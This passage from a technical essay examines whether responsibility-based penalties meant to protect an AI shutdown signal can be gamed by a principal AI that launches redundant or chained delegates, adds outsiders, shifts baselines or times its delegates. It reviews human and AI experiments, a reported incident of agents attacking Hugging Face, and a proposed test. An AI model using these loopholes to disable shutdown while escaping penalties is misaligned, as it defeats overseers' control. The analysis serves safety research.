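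A principal therefore scores below 1 only if no change in its own conduct would have prevented H. It scores 1 for one launch, ten launches or a plan to retry. In effect, this version applies the but-for test to everything the principal did, and gives a graded score only when causes outside the principal's control were enough to produce H.

Equal weights give a different result. When one decision launches ten delegates, the two minimal ways to prevent H are for the principal not to launch or for all ten delegates to hold back. The principal scores 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. The number of delegates makes no difference. A principal with a single obedient delegate also gets 1/2, while one that blocks the signal itself gets 1.

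Longer chains lower the average further. If the principal's instruction passes through r delegates in a row, any one of them could have interrupted it. There are then r + 1 causes, and the principal is part of only one, so its average is 1/(r + 1), or 1/11 for a chain of ten delegates.

The effect is much larger when the principal combines length with redundancy. Suppose one decision starts ten channels, each with two delegates in a row. To prevent H without changing the principal's decision, we must interrupt every channel at one of its two delegates, and there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to do that. The principal's decision is one cause among 1,025, so its average is 1/1,025.

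Averaging also brings back the problem with ten separate launches, which taking the highest score handles correctly. Suppose the principal remembers its launches and each launch starts one delegate. We can interrupt each channel at the launch or at the delegate, which gives 1,024 causes. If a cause includes j launches, where j is at least 1, the repair subtracts all but the earliest, and the principal scores 1/(11 − j). The principal's average degree of responsibility over all 1,024 causes is about 0.18. For n delegates the average is close to 2/(n + 1), so it keeps falling as the principal adds delegates.

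| The principal's plan | Average with equal weights | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Block the signal itself | 1 | 1 |
| One launch, any number of delegates side by side | 1/2 | 1 |
| One launch, a chain of ten delegates | 1/11 | 1 |
| Ten launches in turn, one delegate each | about 0.18 | 1 |
| One launch, ten channels of two delegates each | 1/1,025 | 1 |

The argument for averaging is that an agent that takes part in more of the causes had more power over the outcome. This is plausible for card players, who have similar roles and did not design the game. But in a plan with delegates, most of the causes are points where somebody else could have interrupted the plan, and the principal decides how many there are. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that an agent's degree is 1 if it alone had full control over the outcome. A principal with obedient delegates does not meet this condition, because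 the model allows for the delegates disobeying, even if they never would. If the modeller treated the delegates as part of the environment, like the opponents in the card game, the average would return to 1.

Even if we take the highest score, the principal can still escape some responsibility, because the repair subtracts only the agent's own actions. Suppose a deputy would have launched the delegates if the principal had not. To prevent H, we must cancel the principal's launch and hold the deputy back. Holding the deputy back is not the principal's own action, so it counts in full and the principal's degree is 1/2. With nine such deputies, it is 1/10. If the principal appointed the deputies and the model includes the appointments, the principal could have prevented H by appointing nobody and launching nothing, so its degree is 1. The repair therefore works only if the model includes how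 the deputies came to be in place.

### What it costs to compute the score

A penalty also requires a score that somebody can calculate. Calculating a degree of responsibility means searching through combinations of changes, and the number of combinations can double with each extra variable.

Computer scientists have established how hard it is, in the worst case, to compute the degree of responsibility. For models in which every variable has two values, *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* relates the problem to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check given a solution, though finding the solution may be very hard. One can find the degree by repeatedly asking whether it is at least some value, halving the range with each answer. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, but each question may be as hard as any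 in NP. Chockler and Halpern proved that when variables can have more values, the questions come from a class believed to be harder still. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) uses the same halving method for the updated definition of causation.

Many team plans are easier. Alechina and colleagues showed that if a plan succeeds only when every task in a fixed set gets done, the degrees can be computed in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the plan's size. The running example is such a plan, because the signal works only if every delegate holds back. If some tasks can be completed in alternative ways, computing the degrees can again be as hard as any problem in NP.

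The most important question for the principal is whether its degree is 1 under the repaired rule with the highest score. Answering this can take much less computation than the full calculation. In the running example, acting more never prevents H, so we can switch off all of the principal's launches at once and see whether H still occurs. In models where actions can have opposing effects, we might have to try many alternatives.

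Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) developed an approximate method for such models in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*. It searches a tree of possible changes, spends more time on branches that have produced high scores, and discards branches that cannot affect the result. They tested it on three card games. In Euchre and Spades with ten cards per hand, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 and 350,000 simulated steps. An exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades.

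These figures assume that the investigator knows all the chance events that affected the game. When the method had to infer them, its largest error in either player's degree of responsibility was at most 0.25 in more than three-quarters of the runs. Triantafyllou and Radanovic point out that the exact degrees may be impossible to recover, even with unlimited computing power, if the record of a game leaves too much uncertain. Their program also uses the m/k rule without the 2022 repair, so an agent that planned to retry could still lower its score.

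Both experiments considered only sets of at most four actions, counting the cause and the contingency together. This is a more serious problem for a penalty, because redundancy makes the sets larger and the search cannot find any set above the limit. Triantafyllou and colleagues chose the limit because large sets are hard to interpret and describe a world very different from the actual one, which is a sensible reason when the goal is to explain a card game.

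Suppose the same limit applied to the running example. If the model contains one launch decision, that decision forms a set of one, and the principal still scores 1. The ten delegates form a set of ten, so each scores 0 instead of 1/10. If the principal makes ten separate launches, every set that would prevent H has ten members, and the principal also scores 0. A principal who makes a single launch alongside four unconnected parties scores 0 instead of 1/5, because the set has five members. With the limit, a fifth separately launched channel lowers the principal's highest score from 1 to 0.

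## Do measures of the difference an agent made work better?

Another approach is to measure how much the outcome, or its probability, depended on what the agent did, rather than count how many other things would have had to change. Delegates usually get even lower responsibility scores this way, because each of them makes almost no difference. The principal gets a higher score, as a designer would want, provided that its whole decision to launch is compared with launching no delegates. But its score can still be low if H was likely to happen anyway.

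### Guaranteeing a harm and allowing it

Parker and colleagues distinguish passive from active responsibility. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened but for the agent's acts, with everyone else's acts held fixed. An agent is actively responsible if its plan guaranteed the outcome whatever the other agents did. Nobody is responsible in either sense for something inevitable, such as the sun rising.

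In the running example, each delegate guaranteed H and is actively responsible for it, but none is passively responsible, because none is a but-for cause.

Both notions can fail in the same case. In Parker and colleagues' example, three men push a heavy car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man could have guaranteed the result alone or prevented it by stopping. A principal can copy this by making H require two delegates and launching three, only one more than needed. No delegate is then actively or passively responsible.

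A principal can avoid active responsibility even more easily if its delegates are agents that could refuse, because launching them does not guarantee H. Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has a plan for which it cannot expect to be actively responsible, and suggest that designers could formally verify that an artificial agent will never be actively responsible. But a principal could pass this check and still launch ten delegates.

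Whether the principal is passively responsible depends on what it means to hold the delegates' acts fixed. In the 2023 paper, a plan is a fixed list of actions. If the principal creates the delegates, they cannot act unless it launches them, so it could have prevented H and is passively responsible. But if it instructs agents that already exist, their lists include blocking the signal even without the instruction, so H occurs anyway and the principal is not passively responsible. The 2024 paper avoids this problem by letting strategies depend on what has happened so far. A delegate's strategy can then be to block the signal only if instructed.

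Passive responsibility is much harder to dilute when an agent assesses it in advance. Parker and colleagues' agents know nothing about what the others will do, so each of ten delegates must allow for the possibility that the other nine hold back and H depends on that delegate alone. Each therefore anticipates passive responsibility, and so would each of a thousand. This protection relies on the agent taking every possibility into account, however unlikely. Parker and colleagues mention beliefs about other agents' likely actions as a possible extension, but an agent with such beliefs could dismiss the case in which the others hold back.

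### Regret and excuses

Their later paper connects passive responsibility with regret, a standard idea in decision theory. An agent's regret is the gap between the result it got and the best result it could have got, given what everyone else did. Since the agent doesn't know what others will do, it considers the worst regret each strategy could lead to. Parker and colleagues prove that a strategy minimizes anticipated passive responsibility if and only if it minimizes this worst-case regret. They measure both by comparing which of the agent's values are satisfied by the actual result and which by an alternative result.

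Suppose the principal values a working shutdown signal more than finishing some task, and launching the delegates would finish the task but block the signal. If others might leave the signal alone, a principal that minimizes regret won't launch the delegates, because launching risks losing the signal, which it would regret more than leaving the task unfinished.

Now suppose an outsider has already made the signal permanently ineffective. H will occur whatever the principal does, so the principal's choice affects only the task, and minimizing regret requires the launch. Parker and colleagues give a similar case, in which a customer prevents a cleaning robot from completing any of its tasks. The robot is then responsible for nothing, whichever strategy it chooses.

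This permission is fairly narrow because it applies only if H is certain whatever anyone else does. If the outsider might still relent, the worst case includes a signal that would have worked, so the principal must hold back.

The paper also defines a more lenient notion that allows excuses, because sometimes every strategy carries a risk of responsibility and the agent cannot tell which is safer. Parker and colleagues let an agent excuse its choice by naming a way the others could have acted that would have made this choice strictly better than the alternative its accuser proposes.

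The principal can meet this condition easily. Launching would at least have finished the task if outsiders had blocked the signal, so the possibility of such outsiders gives the principal an excuse, even if none of them did anything. A stricter version requires the hypothetical advantage to be at least as large as the actual loss. This would rule out the excuse, because the signal matters more than the task, but Parker and colleagues decided against it because it can lead to circular preferences among strategies.

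### Taking away another agent's options

Researchers who study robots and self-driving vehicles have a measure that does not require a list of good and bad outcomes. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, score an agent by how far it reduces what another agent can safely do. They consider every acceleration open to the affected agent over a short period and discard those that would lead to a collision. Let V(actual) be the volume of the options that remain, and V(normal) the volume that would have remained if the agent being scored had made its normal move. Then

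score = (V(normal) − V(actual)) / V(normal)

with the result limited to the range from −1 to 1. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's safe options scores 0.3. If the pedestrian slows down and gives the robot 10 per cent more options, the pedestrian scores −0.1.

The authors point out that the measure fails when harm is overdetermined. In their example, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them, leaving it no safe option. If either had made its normal move of staying still, the other would still have hit the third agent, so each scores 0. The third agent also scores 0 for its own trajectory, because the others left it no choice.

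In a follow-up, *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the actions of a whole group with normal moves at once. They simulated a robot crossing the paths of seven pedestrians. The individual scores showed the robot restricting only three of them, but the group analysis showed it contributing to restrictions on all seven.

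Their procedure tests single agents first, then pairs, then larger groups. Ten redundant delegates are the worst case for this search, because none of the 1,022 smaller groups makes a difference and the procedure must test them all before it reaches the full ten. It would then find that the ten delegates together were responsible, but a designer would still need a rule for dividing the penalty among them.

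### How much more likely did the agent make the harm?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base blame on probabilities. They compare the act that the agent chose, a, with an alternative, b:

δ(a, b) = max(0, P(H if a) − P(H if b))

This is how much more likely a makes H than b would have. They then reduce it if b would have been costly:

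blameworthiness of a relative to b = δ(a, b) × (N − max(c(b) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of this expression over all alternatives.

The cost term deals with cases like Bob's, in which he could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1 by doing nothing, but few people would blame him. His blameworthiness is close to 0 if N is close to the cost of his life, and a larger N gives that cost less weight.

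We can apply the formula to the ten channels that each work with probability 0.3, leaving costs aside for now. H occurs with probability 0.972 if all ten delegates act, and 0.960 if one of them holds back. Each delegate's blameworthiness is the difference, 0.3 × 0.7^9, or about 0.012. The principal chooses between launching all ten and launching none. H can't occur if it launches none, so the principal's blameworthiness is about 0.972.

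| Delegates | Each delegate's degree of blame (Chockler and Halpern) | Each delegate's blameworthiness | Principal's blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.210 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.072 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.012 | 0.972 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |

Adding delegates dilutes their blameworthiness much faster than it does under Chockler and Halpern's measure. Ten delegates have a combined blameworthiness of only 0.12, although together they raise the probability of H by 0.97. The principal cannot lower its own score by adding delegates, because each one makes H more likely.

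That result requires someone to score the launch as a single decision. If the principal instead makes ten separate decisions, and at each one expects to make the other nine launches regardless, each launch adds only 0.012 and the ten scores add up to 0.12. A designer can prevent this by comparing each launch with stopping just before it. The scores are then 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on, which add up to 0.972.

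The cost term also lets the principal lower its score by raising the cost of not launching. Suppose launching costs nothing, N is 10, and the principal has signed a contract under which not launching would cost it 8. Its blameworthiness falls from 0.972 to 0.972 × 2/10, or about 0.19. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave it partly to the modeller to decide which costs count. A designer of a penalty meant to protect shutdown could reasonably ignore any cost the agent brought on itself.

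### Compared with what?

Every measure of difference needs a baseline, meaning the alternative with which we compare the agent's act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider all the available alternatives and use the one that gives the highest blame. If we ignore costs, this means that

blameworthiness = P(H if a) − lowest P(H) the agent could have achieved

The second term is the same whatever the agent does, so an agent that minimizes its blameworthiness just minimizes the probability of H. Building in redundancy therefore doesn't help the principal.

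It also means the penalty no longer works as a rule about the agent's own conduct. Suppose outsiders will block the signal with probability 0.9 and the principal could stop them. If the principal does nothing, its blameworthiness is 0.9, so it has the same incentive to intervene as an agent whose goal is to keep shutdown signals working.

A fixed baseline would remove this incentive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use one for praise, comparing praiseworthy acts only with a default, typically doing nothing. If they compared acts with every alternative, Bob would get full credit when he does nothing and Tom lives, since he could have shot Tom. A penalty could likewise compare the launch only with launching nobody, so the principal would not be penalized for failing to stop outsiders.

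But the result can depend on the choice of a fixed baseline. In the 2025 paper by George and colleagues, an agent that makes its normal move scores 0 by definition. They examined an encounter in which one agent meets two others head-on and all three give way. If the norm was not to yield, the lone agent's move counted as increasing the options of both others, but if the norm was for everyone to yield to the left, the same move counted as reducing the options of one of them. They consider the design of acceptable baselines an open challenge.

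The most dangerous baseline to measure the principal against would be its own usual behaviour. If it normally launches ten delegates, launching ten would score 0, and if it normally launches nine, launching ten would score 0.012. The principal could therefore escape the penalty by routinely launching redundant delegates.

### "It would have happened anyway"

Choosing a baseline for the principal's own conduct leaves open what to assume about everyone else's. Suppose outside parties will cause H with probability 0.9, independently of the principal, which can't stop them. The probability of H is 0.9 if the principal launches no delegates and about 0.997 if it launches all ten. Its blameworthiness is the difference, about 0.097, which is a tenth of what it was without the outsiders, although its plan is the same. If the outsiders were certain to cause H, its blameworthiness would be 0.

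Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns the principal more blame here. If we model the outsiders as one party, the principal's degree of responsibility is 1/2 when both the principal and the outsiders cause H, and 1 when only the principal does. The principal's degree of blame is then 0.972 × (0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.53.

There is a good argument for the lower figure. It would be strange to blame someone for deaths they could not have prevented. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent who can pull a lever to reduce one person's probability of death from 1 to 0.2, while five other people will die whatever the agent does. An agent who does not pull the lever is to blame for that one person's death, to degree 0.8 if pulling it has no downside, but not for the other five.

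But everyone involved may be able to make the same argument. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a group of fishermen who all overfish, so the stocks collapse. A fisherman who expects the others to overfish has little blame, because limiting his own catch would probably change nothing. His blame is even lower if there are more fishermen or if the expected catch is further above the sustainable level. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it "somewhat disconcerting" that each of N fishermen could have much less than 1/N of the blame. They suggest also judging the fishermen as a collective, whose blame would be close to 1, but leave open how to allocate that blame.

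Unlike the fishermen, who did not create one another, a principal may have helped create the outsiders it cites. Suppose it first persuades them to act and then launches its delegates. If it was going to launch anyway, persuading them raises the probability of H only from 0.972 to 0.997, so that step scores about 0.025. Once they have agreed, the launch scores 0.097. The whole plan scores 0.997 compared with doing neither, and each step scores so much lower only because we treat the other as given.

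Blameworthiness also depends on the principal's beliefs. If the principal thought the outsiders would succeed with probability 0.99, its blameworthiness would be about 0.01. As with degree of blame, the modeller can replace the agent's probabilities with more appropriate ones. An auditor could estimate what the outsiders would have done, although this estimate might be hard to obtain.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects more directly. He imagines a firing squad whose members are all certain that the others will fire. None of them affects the probability of the death, so a test based only on that probability would make nobody responsible, which he considers unacceptable. He proposes that an agent who caused an outcome is responsible for it if either of these conditions holds:

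- the agent could have made the outcome less likely; or
- the agent could have made itself less likely to cause the outcome, without changing the outcome's probability.

Beckers defines causation using a version of the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each member of the firing squad passes this test and could have avoided causing the death by not firing, so each is responsible.

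The probability of the outcome comes first because an agent that cared only about not causing a harm might make that harm more likely. In another of Beckers's examples, two switches control a bomb. An assassin believes with probability 0.6 that his colleague will turn on the first switch, which would set off the bomb. The assassin can make the explosion certain by turning on the second switch. Because of how the detonators are wired, this lowers the probability that his own choice causes the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4, so an assassin who wanted only to avoid causing the explosion would turn on the second switch.

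Beckers's degree of responsibility combines the two considerations:

degree = increase in P(outcome) + α × increase in P(causing the outcome)

He measures both increases against the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, and breaks ties by the probability of causing the outcome. He ignores the second term if it is negative. The designer chooses α, and an agent that did not cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. He suggests that an AI system could use such a definition by trying to avoid responsibility for harmful outcomes. This is close to the penalty considered here.

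In the running example, a delegate whose channel works has degree 0.012 + 0.3α. The second term doesn't depend on the number of other delegates, so redundancy can no longer reduce the degree to almost zero. If outsiders are certain to block the signal at the same moment as the delegates, the principal's degree is 0.972α instead of 0. If the outsiders act with probability 0.9, it is 0.097 + 0.972α.

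The principal can still lower its score by changing when its delegates act. Suppose it instructs them to wait and block the signal only if the outsiders fail. H is just as likely as before, but the principal now causes H only when the outsiders fail and at least one channel works, which has probability 0.097. Its degree is 0 if the outsiders succeed and 0.097 + 0.097α if the delegates have to act. With α = 1, the second figure is 0.19, compared with 1.07 when the delegates don't wait.

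## Has anyone been seen to spread blame this way?

Experiments have tested parts of the argument, mostly on people. Observers generally assign a person less responsibility for harm when someone else's action would have been enough to cause it, and people generally do more harm when their own choice is less likely to matter. These effects are smaller than the formulas would suggest, and results for AI systems are mixed. None of the experiments tests a principal who chooses how many delegates to use and is penalized for its own share of the responsibility.

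### How observers judge people who could have been replaced

In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked people to rate how responsible craftspeople were for building a ship. Each ship needed a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor, and the village had up to three spare workers in each trade. Participants held a worker less responsible when there were more spares. The first spare made the most difference, as Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts.

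Each of the three experiments had 100 participants. Half the participants rated gears in a machine instead of craftspeople, with similar results, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on moral judgement. The second experiment also varied how busy the replacements were. Craftspeople with four busy replacements averaged 69.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those with four readily available replacements averaged 63.3. The researchers' model predicted a rating of about 77 with no replacements.

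Redundancy therefore reduces the responsibility people assign by much less than the formula implies. If four others had to be unavailable before a worker became pivotal, the formula would reduce the worker's degree of responsibility by four-fifths, to 1/5, but participants' ratings fell by less than one-fifth. Some people may not reduce responsibility for this reason at all. In the first experiment, a model that assigned equal responsibility to every contributor better fit the ratings of 18 of the 50 people who rated craftspeople.

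Every ship in these experiments was a success, so the ratings measure credit. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern, but they did not test this. Their replacements were also on standby, so the results are more relevant to a principal with nine delegates in reserve than to one whose ten delegates all act.

In another study, people's judgments of responsibility depended surprisingly little on whether a different choice would have changed the outcome. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The commutes came in pairs with identical events, but in only one of each pair would the human have arrived on time by making a different decision about who should drive. The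 human's responsibility rating was higher in that commute by an average of 6.48 points out of 100, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.75 to 13.78, so there may have been no effect. The AI's responsibility ratings closely followed how long it had driven. The researchers did not vary redundancy, but their results suggest that people judge an agent partly by how much it did.

The most relevant evidence about principals comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), which reports five studies with British and American participants. Participants read about a user whose AI system stole money from bank accounts. The user's average blame rating was about 87 out of 100 when the user ordered the theft, and 50 when the user only told the AI to make money and the AI chose to steal.

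Carro and Lagnado then divided the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. This did not significantly change the user's blame when the user had ordered the theft. But when the user had only asked for money, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2. Different participants read the two versions, 56 the original and 80 the divided one.

The researchers compare this drop to earlier findings about overdetermined outcomes, but the model and the tool worked in sequence, and neither was a backup for the other. The user's blame fell even though the theft seemed to depend more on the user in the divided version. Participants rated the likelihood of the theft without the user at 31 out of 100 in that version and 41 in the original. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, adding a link to a chain would not have changed the user's degree of responsibility.

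In another study, the AI gave the instructions and a human stole the money. An AI that ordered the theft received a blame rating of 57, compared with 87 for a human who gave an AI the same order. An AI that only told the human to make money received 26.

A designer could replace the formula with people's judgements, for instance by training an AI on their ratings of its responsibility. These studies suggest that such a penalty would be harder to dilute with redundant delegates. But it could reward a principal for giving vague instructions through intermediaries, which takes less effort than launching nine unnecessary delegates.

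### Do people do more harm when their choice is less likely to matter?

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants could take €10 and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, though participants learned this only afterwards. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which would die if even one member took the money. Each group member is in the position of a delegate in the running example.

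Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of the 128 people in groups (p = 0.04). Every group included at least one person who took it, so all of the groups' mice died.

Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let p be the probability, in one member's opinion, that the other seven will all refuse. Let c be the moral cost to that member of the mice dying, measured in multiples of what €10 is worth to them. Refusing gives up the €10 and saves the mice only with probability p, so someone who cares about consequences takes the money when

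p × c ≤ 1

A person who decides alone is certain to make a difference (p = 1), so they take the money only if their moral cost c is at most 1, the value of the money. If p is 1/4, people with moral costs up to four times that value will take it too. A delegate that knew about the other nine was easier to recruit for the same reason, but this model uses the probability of making a difference, not Chockler and Halpern's fraction.

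The participants' beliefs fit this explanation. Those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to take the money, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14 per cent of people would refuse the money however unlikely they were to be pivotal, so a principal could not recruit them by saying that others would act anyway.

In a second experiment, a donation to a charity for children with cancer replaced the mice, and the effect was larger. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent took €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3 per cent of 120 people in groups of eight (p = 0.004). When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the choice, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and barely changed among people deciding alone. People in the groups had at first overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the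 outcome, so they became more selfish with experience.

In another version, 240 people in groups of eight chose in turn, and each could see what the earlier members had done. Once somebody had taken the money and destroyed the donation, about 95 per cent of the later members took the money too. A principal could create the same situation by launching its delegates one at a time and telling each new one that H was already certain.

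There may be other reasons for the difference between groups and individuals. Falk and colleagues mention that people may not want to give up €10 while selfish members of their group keep theirs. This could account for some of the gap, but it wouldn't explain why people who decided alone responded differently to experience than those in groups.

These experiments support the claim that redundancy makes delegates more willing to take part. They don't show anyone creating redundancy on purpose, because the researchers set the group sizes and participants couldn't add members.

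### What people do when they can delegate

In experiments on delegation, participants act as the principal, but with only one delegate. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman asked people to divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could use ChatGPT to carry out the transfer, but it only gave the stranger a payment code and made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent used it anyway, and these people gave significantly less. Participants who considered the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it.

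Participants chose whether to use the AI, so those who did might have given less anyway. But people with more generous dispositions were more likely to use it, which makes this explanation less plausible. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that the AI let people offload some of their moral responsibility.

The effect of vague instructions appears again in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments where people could earn more by misreporting die rolls or income. In the first two main studies, with 597 and 801 participants, each reported die roll earned between one and six cents. About 95 per cent of people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who gave a machine explicit rules, about 50 per cent of those who chose example data to train it, and about 15 per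 cent of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The last figure partly reflects how the researchers counted honesty, because six of the dial's seven settings counted as cheating. But the main results also held when the researchers used the size of the reports instead. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter said they were asking for any cheating, similar to the result with explicit rules. People seem to cheat more when they don't have to spell out what the machine should do.

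Principals also choose delegates that suit them. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past reports, and people preferred dishonest ones. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which principals tended to choose the agents who would give the least to others. But the paper itself reports that delegation can make people behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, so the effect of delegation depends on the situation.

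Together these studies make it plausible that people use delegates to feel or appear less responsible. They do this by choosing a willing delegate and leaving the method open, which takes only one delegate.

### Do AI systems behave this way?

An AI delegate may need less persuasion than a human one. Köbis and colleagues instructed both people and language models to cheat as much as possible. The people complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a task about evading tax. An explicit prohibition at the end of the instructions reduced compliance the most. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current systems may behave differently. If delegates comply this readily, a principal doesn't need redundancy to recruit them, and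 its remaining reasons to use redundancy are to make the outcome more reliable and to lower its own responsibility score.

Evidence that AI agents take less responsibility in larger groups is inconsistent. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), 26 simulated agents in groups of two, three or six faced a scenario in which someone was having an epileptic seizure. In one design, the share of agents that took responsibility fell from 100 per cent in pairs to 62 per cent in threes and 38 per cent in sixes. In another design, it stayed near 100 per cent. The researchers were trying to reproduce the results of a classic experiment on people, so they counted the second design as a failure. The decline shows that an agent can imitate diffusion of responsibility, but it is poor evidence that agents built for other purposes would do so.

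*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested more recent models on three sets of tasks while varying the number of simulated agents. Mentioning an auditor that had not endorsed anything changed accuracy by at most 0.04 in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 0.98 to 0.25. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was usually lowest with two agents and partly recovered as more were added. The Claude model's accuracy stayed the same in all fifteen conditions.

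If these models were dividing responsibility by the number of agents, the decline should have been steady. The recovery suggests that at least part of the effect had another cause. The study also measured mistakes in reasoning, and a model that makes more mistakes alongside other agents is not necessarily more willing to cause harm.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) comes closer to the subject of blame because it asked each member of a pair what share of an outcome they were responsible for. Each trial ended in either a "harvest" or a "capture". After a capture, people's answers depended more on their position relative to their partner's, while the language-model agents' answers depended on it less. An AI's own account of its responsibility may therefore be a poor basis for a penalty. The study covered only pairs, so it cannot show what happens as an agent adds delegates.

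*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies diffusion of responsibility in cooperative teams whose members have each been trained to behave as their developers intend. It builds on a finding by Shen and colleagues that good behaviour in individual agents may not always carry over to a group. A principal's delegates might therefore cause H together even if each would refuse to cause it alone.

Large groups of AI agents have already caused harm outside the laboratory. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the previous month. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. We can't calculate any agent's degree of responsibility from these counts, because they don't show how many agents the attack needed. The counts are also not evidence that the agents were trying to lower a responsibility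 score.

### An experiment that would test it

None of these studies gave an AI a penalty on its own responsibility, through training or a prompt, and then counted how many delegates it used. The evidence that an AI would exploit such a penalty is therefore indirect, and the failure is still a prediction from the formulas.

A fairly simple direct test could put the AI in a simulation where it can finish a task only by launching delegates, and where any one delegate also causes a harmless stand-in for H, such as another player losing points. The delegates would be simple programs that always obey and succeed, so launching more than one would have no practical use. The AI would gain 0.5 for finishing the task and lose 0.01 for each delegate, and it would decide on each launch separately.

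The researchers would then compare three penalties for the harm. One group of AIs receives no penalty. A second receives a penalty equal to the highest degree of responsibility of any single launch, which is 1/n for n delegates. A third receives a penalty of 1 if it launches any delegates, since the harm would not have happened without them.

| Penalty | Payoff with no delegates | With one | With ten | Best choice |
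|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.49 | 0.40 | One delegate |
| 1/n | 0 | −0.51 | 0.30 | Ten delegates |
| 1 for any launch | 0 | −0.51 | −0.60 | No delegates |

With the 1/n penalty, the payoff is 0.5 − 1/n − 0.01n, which is highest at n = 10. An AI that games the penalty should therefore launch about ten delegates in that condition, and fewer in the other two. If it launches ten in all three, it is probably being thorough rather than gaming the penalty.

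Reliable delegates are important to this design. If each succeeded only three times in ten, the best number of delegates would be eight with no penalty and eleven with a penalty on the highest degree of blame. That gap would be much harder to detect than the gap between one and ten.

An AI trained on these payoffs for long enough would probably find the best choice, which would confirm the arithmetic but reveal little about the AI. Researchers would learn more by explaining the penalty to a language model in a prompt and seeing what it does without practice, or by training it in one simulation and testing it in another that looks different. If it launched no delegates, they would need to find out whether it had missed the loophole or had seen it and declined to use it. They could do this by asking it to calculate its score for one delegate and for ten.

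## Does dividing a fixed total among the agents help?

If we score ten redundant delegates by the difference each one made, their scores add up to only a small part of the harm they cause together. We can correct this by fixing the total first and then dividing it among the agents, so that any responsibility one agent avoids falls on another. The usual rule for this is the Shapley value, which gives each agent its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. Under this rule, a principal no longer gains by adding spare delegates, but it can gain by making more participants necessary.

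### Two cars at a junction

Mu and Najib demonstrate the rule with their two self-driving cars at a snowy junction, one heading west and the other north. A car that brakes may still slide through the junction, with probability 0.2 for the westbound car and 0.6 for the northbound one. In this case neither brakes, so they crash.

The calculation starts by giving every group of agents a value. This value is the probability of a crash if the group's members do what they actually did and everyone else does whatever makes a crash least likely.

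| Group | What the cars do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Westbound car | Only the northbound car brakes | 0.60 |
| Northbound car | Only the westbound car brakes | 0.20 |
| Both | Neither brakes | 1.00 |

Now let the cars join the group one at a time. If the westbound car joins first, it raises the value from 0.12 to 0.60, a contribution of 0.48. If it joins after the northbound car, it raises the value from 0.20 to 1, a contribution of 0.80. The northbound car contributes 0.08 if it joins first and 0.40 if it joins last. Each car's share is the average of its two contributions:

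westbound share = (0.48 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.64

northbound share = (0.08 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.24

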